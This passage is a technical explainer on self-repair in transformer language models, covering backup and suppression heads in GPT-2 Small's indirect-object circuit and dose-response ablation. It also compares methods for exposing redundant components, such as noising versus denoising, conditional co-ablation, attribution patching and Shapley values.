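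Freezing only one component can also make its part in the repair look small. In the 1B model, one head supplied nearly all the positive response, yet the score still ended up above normal when Gupta and colleagues froze it. When they froze the suppression heads as well, the score fell by 0.815, slightly more than the direct loss. Presumably the suppression heads had hardly responded while the other head could restore the signal, and weakened their suppression once it was frozen.

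### Where self-repair might come from

The researchers who first reported backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In the Hydra study, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it could still strengthen repair in networks that use it. They conjecture, but did not test, that training updates sometimes break a component by accident and so favor networks that can tolerate the loss.

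Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which self-repair would be a by-product of ordinary processing. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job. Normally the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

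Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence comes from adding a head's output to its own input. Certain heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as expected if the output signals that the job is already done. Other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are also known to do the main heads' job on other texts. They began to do it on the tested texts too when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream from the earlier layer where the main heads work. But this deletes everything the layers in between had written, so it is itself a drastic ablation.

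Rushing and Nanda mention, as a point against the hypothesis, that later layers can't easily repeat circuits whose parts have to work in a particular order. They also noticed, without measuring it systematically, that the network did not seem to repair induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Later measurements make that observation less certain. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed 63.7% of the ability to continue repeated sequences in the most affected model and only 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. The remaining ability doesn't establish repair, since other heads may have been doing the same work before the ablation.

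If the hypothesis holds for Othello-GPT, any later layers that can compute the board might correct for a missing board representation just as they refine an imperfect one.

Repair may also be a side effect of putting the network into a state that no input would produce. Normalisation is the clearest example, and attention is another. An attention head uses a softmax to divide its attention among positions, so the weights add up to 1. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the attention score of the first position, its weight moves to the second, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Only removing both scores lowers it to 0. They found cases close to this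 in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

This could happen when the network represents the board at many positions, but only if the deletion changes where the head attends. If the deletion removes the board from one position and leaves the attention weights unchanged, the head loses that position's contribution. In the example, the output would fall to 0.5.

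Side effects of this kind probably don't explain all the compensation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for only part of the repair they measured. Gupta and colleagues also saw compensation when they used deliberately crude rounding to reduce the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, instead of ablating the heads. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the score fell by only 0.54. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded even when they kept a neuron's activation between its values on a true statement and on the statement's false counterpart. Each value was natural by itself, but its combination with the rest of the network's activity may not have been.

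### From logits to world states

The Hydra study and Rushing and Nanda's experiments both measure changes in output logits. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether features, the properties a network represents internally, also show a Hydra effect. They say later layers might replace an ablated layer's missing features as well as its effect on the logits, and that finding out would require ablating several components. Rushing and Nanda likewise question how far their mechanisms apply to heads that work through other components.

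The formula for self-repair doesn't work for a board representation if the output is a move's logit, because the representation has almost no direct effect on that logit. If deleting the representation leaves the logit unchanged, the formula gives 0 − 0 = 0 whether the network never used the representation or later layers restored it completely.

One remedy would be to replace the logit with a probe's score for a square in a later layer. The residual stream is a sum, so a linear probe's score is also a sum of what each component wrote along the probe's direction. The formula then becomes

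repair of the state = change in the later score − change in the score at the deletion

Suppose the score that separates "mine" from "yours" is 4 at layer 4 and 5 at layer 6, so the two layers in between add 1. Deleting the state at layer 4 changes the score there by −4, to 0, but changes the score at layer 6 by only −2, to 3. The repair is the difference between these changes, −2 − (−4) = 2. Without repair, the two layers would still have added 1, and the score at layer 6 would have been 1. Unlike the probe's accuracy, this calculation separates what later layers always write from what they write because of the deletion.

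The comparison needs the same probe direction at both layers, applied to the residual stream before normalisation, because normalisation rescales the stream and would change the score. The result is still a net figure, and it can't distinguish a backup from a suppressor.

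## Testing whether backups switch on or a standing opposition relaxes

A later component that offsets an ablation may be a backup, like b in toy network B, or a suppressor, like n in network S. Both can produce the same net repair.

The two explanations differ in what the ablated component did on the unmodified run. If a backup replaced it, the component had been supplying part of the output, and the ablation failed to show this. If a suppressor relaxed, it had been cancelling part of what the component wrote. The evidence on this question comes from language models, and most of it from a single circuit.

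### The name-moving heads of GPT-2 Small

The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how this works in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

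The main name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (L9H6 is layer 9, head 6, both counted from 0). Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to the right name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call these negative name movers.

Ablating the name movers led other heads, called backup name movers, to take over their function. The ablation replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name comes next, but not which one.

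When Gong and colleagues measured the circuit again in 2026, removing all three name movers lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits on their prompts. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then froze the backups at their normal outputs while the name movers were missing, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because other components responded more once the backups could not. With the normalisation layers frozen, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling by those layers was not the main cause of that growth.

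The eight heads contributed 0.57 logits before the ablation, so as a group they were neither dormant nor opposed to the right answer. Their response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that, on ordinary text, when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the negative head L10H7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

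The head's weights fit this description. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. For 95.72%, the head attends to the token more than to any other when the model is predicting it. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except these two operations, which accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

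Copy suppression produces self-repair without any backup. When the name movers are ablated, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from the "Mary" logit. McDougall and colleagues compared the direct contributions of later heads before and after they ablated the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase in these contributions. Much of the rest came from backup heads, whose contributions had not been strongly negative before the ablation.

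When the name movers write a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. The name movers therefore suppress the backup heads in the intact model, and ablating the name movers removes that suppression.

The groups also differ in which parts of the name movers' output they respond to. The negative heads respond partly to the direction that raises the predicted name's logit and partly to the rest of the output. For most backup heads, removing the correct name's direction from the change in that output hardly altered the response. A backup for a world representation might likewise respond to something other than the directions a probe finds. It would then switch on when the whole component is ablated, but not when only the probe's directions are deleted.

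Wang and colleagues speculate that a network lowers the logit of its own answer to hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned the model from overconfident to underconfident on balance, though they note that this may be incidental. In the smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the margin for the right name rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls. They suggest that suppression corrects this overshoot.

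A suppressor that relaxes can restore at most what it subtracts on the unmodified run. In GPT-2 XL, suppression heads lowered the margin by 0.41 logits before any ablation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten of the heads that fetch the right name, this suppression shrank by 0.32 logits. Total repair was 0.97 logits, so the suppression heads could not have supplied all of it without starting to support the right name. Other heads and MLP layers added 0.51, and most of the remainder came from normalisation. The limit also varies with model size, from about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one.

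### Every replacement value is a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues challenged the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the components that seem to take over were already responding to the ablated component by a fixed amount per unit of its signal, so when an ablation reduces the signal, the response changes in proportion.

To test this, they needed to vary the signal gradually. They used pairs of inputs that differ in one property, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a(x) be a component's activation on one input and a(x′) its activation on the partner:

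m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Setting the activation to any value v then gives a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

(This λ is unrelated to the layer response that had the same symbol earlier.) A dose of +1 sets the component to its normal value, −1 sets it to its value on the partner input, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between them.

Suppose the activation is 2 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, so that m = 4 and Δ = 4. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/4 = +2. Instead of deleting the signal for "true", it doubles it, because 0 is even further from 6 than 2 is. On the false statement Δ is −4, so the same ablation gives a dose of −2 and overshoots the partner's value. The table shows other replacements for this pair:

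| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or 6 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over some dataset | 5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Resampled from a true statement | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Resampled from a false statement | 6 | −1 | +1 |

Fixing the component's output at any value removes its information about which of the two inputs the network received, but only the midpoint is neutral. After zero ablation, later components receive an exaggerated signal for "true" on both statements.

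Resampling may leave the component unchanged or reverse it completely, depending on which input supplies the replacement. Mean ablation is neutral on average if both classes are equally common, but it can be extreme for a single pair. If the component's activations on the two inputs of a pair were 3.9 and 4.1 and the dataset average were 5, the dose on the first input would be −10. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, doses from mean ablation reached 5.1 in absolute value. For the name mover L9H6, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs.

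Deleting a board representation can have the same problem. Singh, Wen and colleagues deleted the state of Othello-GPT's squares by setting the activations to zero along the probe's directions. If values along one of these directions were normally around 2 for "mine" and 6 for "yours", a zero would give later layers an exaggerated "mine" on every board. A new probe would not detect this, since a constant carries no information. LEACE instead moves the activations to their average, which is close to neutral when the classes are equally common.

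### A nearly straight response

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. They scored each model by the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one. In each model, setting just one or two "core neurons" to the values they had on the partner statement cut this score by 53% to 57%.

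They then set the core neurons to a series of doses and measured later components at each one. To measure a component, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, under the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the score fell. This fall, E, is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that it roughly follows a straight line:

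E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

One neuron in the Llama model has own = −0.015 and γ = −0.032. On the unmodified run, λ is +1 and the neuron contributes −0.047, so it opposes the right verdict. It contributes −0.015 at a dose of 0 and +0.017 at −1. The contribution changes linearly with the dose, so the neuron doesn't switch on at any point. Comparing only the two ends would miss this and show only that the neuron went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it.

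Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, and it could not have made a contribution change sign because it multiplies everything by a positive number.

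These results are good evidence that the components respond gradually, but weaker evidence that they respond linearly. The test concerned only the slope, so the 68 components are those that respond at all. The new doses also lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would fit well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, although it bent only slightly. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off and the line no longer fitted.

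Averaging could also hide switches, because each point on a line is a mean over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If a component switched on abruptly on every input, but at doses that were spread evenly across inputs, the average would be a straight line. Plotting the response for single pairs would show whether this happens.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that the model's weights partly predict the response. The more closely a core neuron's output direction matches a later component's input weights, the stronger the response tends to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). Researchers can therefore identify components likely to respond before ablating anything, but they can't tell from this match which would oppose the signal and which would pass it on. The correlation also isn't evidence against backups that switch on, because those backups would have to receive the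 core's signal through their weights too.

### The dose test on the backup heads

As an independent check, Ahmad and colleagues used the IOI circuit, whose heads other researchers had already identified. They dosed L9H6 and L9H9 together, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they can respond.

Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Five are backup heads, and the other two are the negative head L10H7 and the third name mover, L10H0. Two more backup heads showed no measurable response. The tenth, the negative head L11H10, had a curved response that straightened when the researchers also held L10H7 at its swapped value, which raised the variance explained by a line from 41% to 97%. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues, who found that L11H10 partly takes over when L10H7 is ablated.

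Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup reported in this circuit is the release of a response that was already active. L10H7 responded most strongly by far, with a slope of −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the strongest backup head. L10H7 makes up about two thirds of the ten slopes combined, whereas McDougall and colleagues attributed only 39% of the repair to the two negative heads together. These two figures are not directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover working, swapped the signal instead of deleting it, and counted effects that pass through later heads.

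The conclusions about individual heads are also somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues left the unmodified run out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer had a reliable slope, and one head in an earlier layer appeared to have one even though it cannot respond to the core.

### Where the two accounts disagree

"Counterweight" refers only to a negative slope, so a counterweight need not oppose the answer. L10H0 has a negative slope and is also one of the three name movers that normally supply the answer. It contributes to the right name and would contribute more if the other two wrote less. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured also supported the right name from the start, at least as a group. Such heads have a standing response to the name movers but don't oppose the answer.

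The slope of a component's contribution against a can't distinguish a backup from a suppressor. In toy network B, the backup contributes 3b = 3 − 3a, and in toy network S, the suppressor contributes n = −3a, so both contributions fall by 3 for each unit increase in a. The table adds a network with a true switch, y = 3a + c, where c is 3 if a is below 0.25 and 0 otherwise.

| Second component | Contribution at a = 1 | At a = 0.5 | At a = 0 | Output at a = 1, 0.5 and 0 |
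|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup in B | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Suppressor in S | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3, 1.5, 3 |

An on-off ablation raises the second component's contribution by 3 in every row, so it can't distinguish the mechanisms. A researcher also needs to ablate at half strength, which identifies the switch, and to measure the contribution on the unmodified run, which distinguishes the backup from the suppressor.

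The switch also leaves a trace in the output, which falls to 1.5 when a is halved and recovers when a is gone. So it is worth trying partial ablations even without any idea of where a backup might be. If a partial ablation does more harm than a complete one, something probably switched on in between. (The partial values might also have disrupted the network in some other way, so this is a lead to follow up.)

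A dormant backup can follow the dose law exactly, provided that "own" and γ cancel at λ = +1. They do cancel in the example that Gong and colleagues use to prove that dormant backups can be undetectable. The backup's contribution in that example is proportional to 1 − q, where q is 1 while the primary components are present and 0 once they are removed. If q could change gradually, the contribution would change linearly from zero. The same component can therefore contribute nothing in the intact network, as Gong and colleagues describe, and have a fixed response to the primary components, as Ahmad and colleagues describe.

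It is still disputed whether some components ignore small changes in the signal and respond only when most of it is gone. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out, and their selection of components was not designed to find such cases. They chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so they could easily have missed a backup that works through other later components. They studied one task at one token position, and their only test outside it was on the ten IOI heads.

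However, studies that only delete components provide little evidence that backups switch on. Gong and colleagues saw the response grow as they removed more name movers, which is what a gradual response would produce.

The measurements also differ. The rise from 0.57 to 1.68 is in direct contributions to the logits. Ahmad and colleagues' E includes effects through later components, but leaves out anything a component contributes equally on both members of a pair. A component's value could therefore rise on one measure and stay flat on the other. Recording both measures for the same eight backup heads at every dose would make the accounts much easier to compare.

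Even where the law holds, it describes how each component responds, not how much of the repair these responses account for together. After a full swap of the core neurons in Gemma, one counterweight supplied 31% of the remaining score on true statements, while the corresponding neuron in Llama supplied 1.7%.

### What each account implies about use

Suppose a component directly adds 1 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. If a suppressor had been subtracting 0.4 in response to the component, the component's net effect in the unmodified run was 0.6, which the ablation measured correctly and the direct effect of 1 overstates. If instead a backup added 0.4 after the ablation, the component had been contributing the full 1, and the ablation understated its contribution.

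When ablating a component leaves the logit unchanged, the result is a false negative if a backup fully compensated, but if the component's effect was already fully suppressed, the result correctly shows that it made no net difference. A fixed negative slope is compatible with both cases, so even if Ahmad and colleagues are right about every backup head, that wouldn't show the name movers were unimportant.

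A graded deletion of a world representation could follow the same design. The researcher would set the score that separates "mine" from "yours" on one square to several values between its normal averages for the two. At each value, they would record the logits of the affected moves and what each later component writes along the square's direction. (Including "empty" as a third class would complicate this, because later components that depend on different combinations of the classes would no longer share a single dose.)

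In the earlier example, deleting a score of 4 makes later layers restore 2. If deleting half of the score makes them restore 1, their response is proportional. If they restore nothing, they respond only to a larger loss.

The researcher would then look at what each responding component wrote before the deletion, to tell backups from suppressors. A component that had been writing "yours" on a square marked "mine", and now writes less of it, is a suppressor that has relaxed. A component that had written little or nothing there, and now writes "mine", is a backup. Layer totals are not enough for this test, because a layer that adds 1 overall may contain one head that adds 3 and another that subtracts 2.

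## Removing components together to expose backups

Researchers can tell a backup from a suppressor only if they know which later components respond to an ablation. They found the backup heads in GPT-2 Small because they already knew about the three name movers and removed them all at once. Someone who has deleted a board-state representation and seen no change in the output has no similar list of components to remove together. Testing the remaining components one at a time won't produce that list, because it misses duplicates and dormant backups.

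### Noising and denoising

Two common ablations use a pair of inputs, a normal one and a corrupted one on which the network gives a different answer. Noising tests whether the network needs a component to produce its normal output. It runs the network on the normal input but replaces the component's activity with its activity on the corrupted input. Denoising tests whether restoring a component is enough to recover the normal output. It runs the network on the corrupted input but gives the component the activity it has on the normal input.

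These tests can disagree, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, when components combine like logic gates. An OR gate is on if either input is present, and an AND gate only if both are. An ADDER sums its inputs. A single neuron can behave like any of these. If a and b each supply 1 and x is their sum, then

AND = ReLU(x − 1)

OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

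where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. With both inputs present, x is 2 and both gates give 1. Noising one input lowers x to 1, which turns the AND gate off and leaves the OR gate on. In the corrupted run x starts at 0, and denoising one input raises it to 1, which turns on the OR gate but not the AND gate. So noising finds the inputs of AND gates and misses those of OR gates, while denoising does the opposite. Both find the inputs of an ADDER.

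Toy network D is an OR gate, and the injection test that Mueller recommends for it is a form of denoising. Chen and colleagues searched for connections in GPT-2 Small using both denoising and noising. They classed connections found only by denoising as OR, those found only by noising as AND, and those found by both as ADDER. In the IOI circuit, the connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable copies. But the labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, ADDER connections end up in the AND group.

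Most circuit searches use noising alone, and many are greedy, meaning they permanently discard a component if removing it has little effect. If two components are copies of each other, a greedy search discards the first one it tests and then keeps the other, because removing both would change the output. A circuit that changes between runs is therefore a hint of redundancy. When Chen and colleagues used a method that learns which connections to keep, 1,000-connection circuits from different random seeds differed on about 90 more connections with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined.

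Both tests miss the backup in network B, because b is 0 on both inputs and swapping its value changes nothing. A greedy search that tested a first would discard it, which would make b essential, and the search would then wrongly identify the backup as the main mechanism.

### The interaction between two ablations

To expose either kind of redundancy, the researcher can remove two components together and compare the damage with what the separate removals predict:

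interaction = drop(a and b) − drop(a) − drop(b)

Here each drop is how much the output falls after the removal. The interaction is also how much the effect of removing b changes once a is gone. In network D, removing either copy alone leaves the output unchanged and removing both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3.

The table gives the same calculation for the other toy networks, an AND gate and a plain sum. It also includes the case where the researcher pairs an unused *a* with the route *r* that produces the output.

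| Network | Drop without a | Drop without the second component | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (unused) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unused a with the real route, y = 3r | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D (duplicate) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B (backup) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| S (suppressor) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| AND gate, y = 3·min(a, b) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Sum, y = 1.5a + 1.5b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

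A positive interaction isn't enough to establish redundancy, because a suppressor also produces one. The joint drop distinguishes the two cases, since it is 3 in D and B but 0 in S. The interaction also helps avoid attributing damage to component a when r alone causes it. In the row for that case, removing both components destroys the output, but the interaction is 0.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions among the heads of the IOI circuit. Restoring the name mover L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the margin between the right and wrong names by 2.58 logits, while corrupting it in a normal run lowers the margin by only 0.29. Noising one head at a time, the usual method, therefore reveals about a ninth of the effect this head can have on its own.

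Only some of the heads labelled as backups had a larger effect when the name movers were removed. Removing the name movers raised the effect of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, an interaction of 0.26. But three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers.

The choice of corrupted input also affects how closely noising and denoising agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between them, which shrinks as the activations on the clean and corrupted inputs become more alike. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, noising and denoising produced almost identical rankings of the heads (rank correlation 0.92). When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51. So if a researcher corrupts an Othello game by changing the owner of one disc, close agreement between noising and denoising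 may be weak evidence against redundancy.

Testing every pair is feasible in a small model such as GPT-2 Small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. But testing pairs can miss redundancy when there are more than two copies. If a network computes y = 3·max(a, b, c) and all three copies equal 1, removing any two leaves the output at 3, so every pairwise interaction is 0. GPT-2 Small's heads form 487,344 sets of three, and according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, which is about 2.2 × 10⁴³ for 144 heads.

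### Conditional co-ablation

Someone with a null result already knows one member of the set, namely whatever they ablated. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, uses this to avoid searching all combinations. It takes a primary set of components as given and looks for others that matter more once the primary set is gone:

1. Run the network normally and record its logits.
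2. Remove each candidate by itself and record how the logits change.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate as well and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its normal probability pᵢ:

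size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and v̄ is the weighted average change. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that all logits share, since such a shift doesn't affect the prediction. The researcher then averages the size over prompts.

In toy network B, removing b changes the output by 0 at first and by 3 once a is gone. Squaring both changes and subtracting the first from the second gives b a score of 9 − 0 = 9. The duplicate in D also scores 9, and a bystander scores 0. The suppressor in S scores 0 − 9 = −9 and ranks last, because removing it no longer changes the output once a is gone.

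Steps 1 and 3 take one evaluation each, and steps 2 and 4 take one per candidate. If the primary set is the three name movers, the candidates are GPT-2 Small's other 141 heads, so the procedure takes 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 evaluations, far fewer than testing all pairs of heads.

Step 4 is necessary because, as noted earlier, a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a bystander in the intact network. In the example that Gong and colleagues use to prove this, q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, and a backup b and a bystander n both have an activation of 1. Scaled to match the toy networks, the output is

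y = 3 · (q + (1 − q) · b)

In the intact network q is 1, so b is multiplied by 0, and removing b or increasing it slightly doesn't change the output. The same is true of n, which has the same activation as b but doesn't appear in the formula. Any score computed for one component at a time in the intact network must therefore be the same for b and n. Without the primary set, q is 0 and y = 3b, so the backup supplies the whole output. Removing b then lowers the output to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

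This backup is already active before the ablation but affects the output only afterward, so a search for components that become active after the ablation would miss it.

When several components are removed together, the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more components. In the network with three copies, removing a and b raises the effect of c from 0 to 3, although every pairwise interaction is 0. The method doesn't identify which interactions contributed to the change.

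### Results on the name movers

Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation ranks highly the eight backup heads that earlier research had identified in GPT-2 Small. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, though only four of the eight backups were among its top eight heads. The best of four standard importance scores on the intact network reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their original effect, gave 0.758.

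To test whether removing any important heads would expose the same candidates, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, how far they moved the output, and depth. With these as the primary set, the AUC fell to 0.40 on average. The primary set doesn't have to be complete, as one name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to all three name movers lowered it to 0.74.

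The benchmark is partly circular, because researchers had originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five dormant heads using only measurements on the intact network, and the method scored 0.983 on it. A simpler score, which ranks heads by how closely their output strength tracks that of the name movers across prompts, did nearly as well without removing anything. It reached 0.93 on the original list and 0.955 on the new one. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only scores that treat each component separately.

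To test whether the labelled heads repair anything, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, then froze the top eight labelled heads at their normal outputs. The margin between the right and wrong names fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads (standard deviation 0.37). A bigger fall is not necessarily better evidence of repair. Freezing the heads that tracked the name movers most closely lowered the margin by 1.97, although only three of them were known backups. Freezing the heads selected by another ranking lowered it by 1.62, but that ranking repeatedly selected the negative head L10H7. Freezing a suppressor at its normal output also lowers the margin, because the head keeps subtracting from it.

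They also tested whether adding the heads made the account of the circuit more complete. They switched off every head outside the circuit, removed the name movers, and compared the resulting fall in the margin with the fall from removing them in the full network. The difference, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.24 with the top eight heads added. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. But adding heads chosen only for their effect after the removal lowered it to 0.18, although just one was a known backup, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the right heads are in the circuit.

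Evidence beyond these eight heads is weaker. For four different primary sets in GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues froze each candidate in turn and measured how much it contributed to the repair. The rank correlation between this contribution and the method's score averaged 0.123, or 0.096 without the name movers. It was positive in 11 of 12 tests, so the score has some signal, but not enough to trust its ranking.

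In eight other language models, they removed the heads that continue repeated sequences, together with ten more that the method selected. In every model, this did more harm than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. Removing heads chosen by a gradient method on the intact network did 6.9 times as much harm, so the extra step brought no clear advantage here.

A score based on size also ignores direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L11H2, one of the eight backups, lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact network and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. Its effect changes from hurting the right answer to helping it, but becomes smaller. The signed effect on the relevant logits is therefore worth recording too.

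### Gradient shortcuts

Large models have far too many components to ablate one by one. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − normal activation) · gradient of the output

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. "AtP*" (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two situations in which the method misses important components.

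Saturation is one source of error in gradient-based estimates. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect the head. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation that follows.

The other problem is cancellation, where a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly offset each other. A small error in either estimate can then make the total look negligible. The remedy blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which amounts to freezing that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B for which this helped most, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects,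 as one would expect if later layers were compensating.

In network B, the gradient with respect to a is 3 − 3 = 0, because b falls as a rises. Blocking the gradient through b changes the total to 3, so the correction finds a. It still can't find b, because b's activation is 0 on both inputs. The correction doesn't help with an OR neuron either, because freezing the other copy leaves the neuron saturated.

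Kramár and colleagues aim to reproduce the results of ablating components one at a time, so they don't count it as an error when their method misses a component that those ablations also miss. This may explain why their corrected method scored only 0.665 on the backup heads. The same method scored 0.938, almost the same as the full procedure, when Gong and colleagues applied it before and after removing the name movers and took the difference. A researcher who can't run hundreds of ablations could therefore try the gradient version.

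Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with respect to the weights against ablations in small four-layer transformers. In networks that reverse sequences, removing heads with small gradients but large measured effects cut accuracy by 36 percentage points, while removing heads with large gradients but small measured effects cut it by 10. In networks that sort sequences, removing components with large gradients one at a time lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In the sorting networks, gradients could therefore be used to find components that single ablations missed.

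Ye's claim that the joint damage is 14 times what the individual results predict comes from dividing the joint drop by the average single drop, not by the sum of the single drops. If the joint ablation removed two components, as in Ye's other tests, dividing by the sum would give about 7. The joint drop also ranged from 10 to 73 points among ten networks that differed only in their random seed, so a finding of redundancy in one trained network may not hold for another.

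The accuracy measure may account for some of the excess, because it counts a sequence as right only if every number is right. Suppose an answer is correct as long as its margin is above 0, the margin is 3, and removing either of two components lowers it by 2. Removing one component leaves the answer correct, but removing both makes it wrong. The components then look redundant when measured by accuracy, although their effects on the margin are additive. The usual Othello-GPT score has the same problem, so interactions should be computed from logits.

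### Averaging over many sets

If no primary set is known, one can average a component's effect over many sets of removed components. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the additional damage from removing a component over every order in which one could remove them all. In network D, removing component a before b causes no drop, and removing it after b causes a drop of 3, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The duplicate b also gets 1.5, and the two values add up to the joint drop of 3.

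The Shapley value finds redundant components but doesn't distinguish between their arrangements. In D, B, the AND gate and the plain sum, both components get 1.5. Only the suppressor in S stands out, with −1.5. The values also shrink as the number of copies grows, so each of ten copies would get 0.3.

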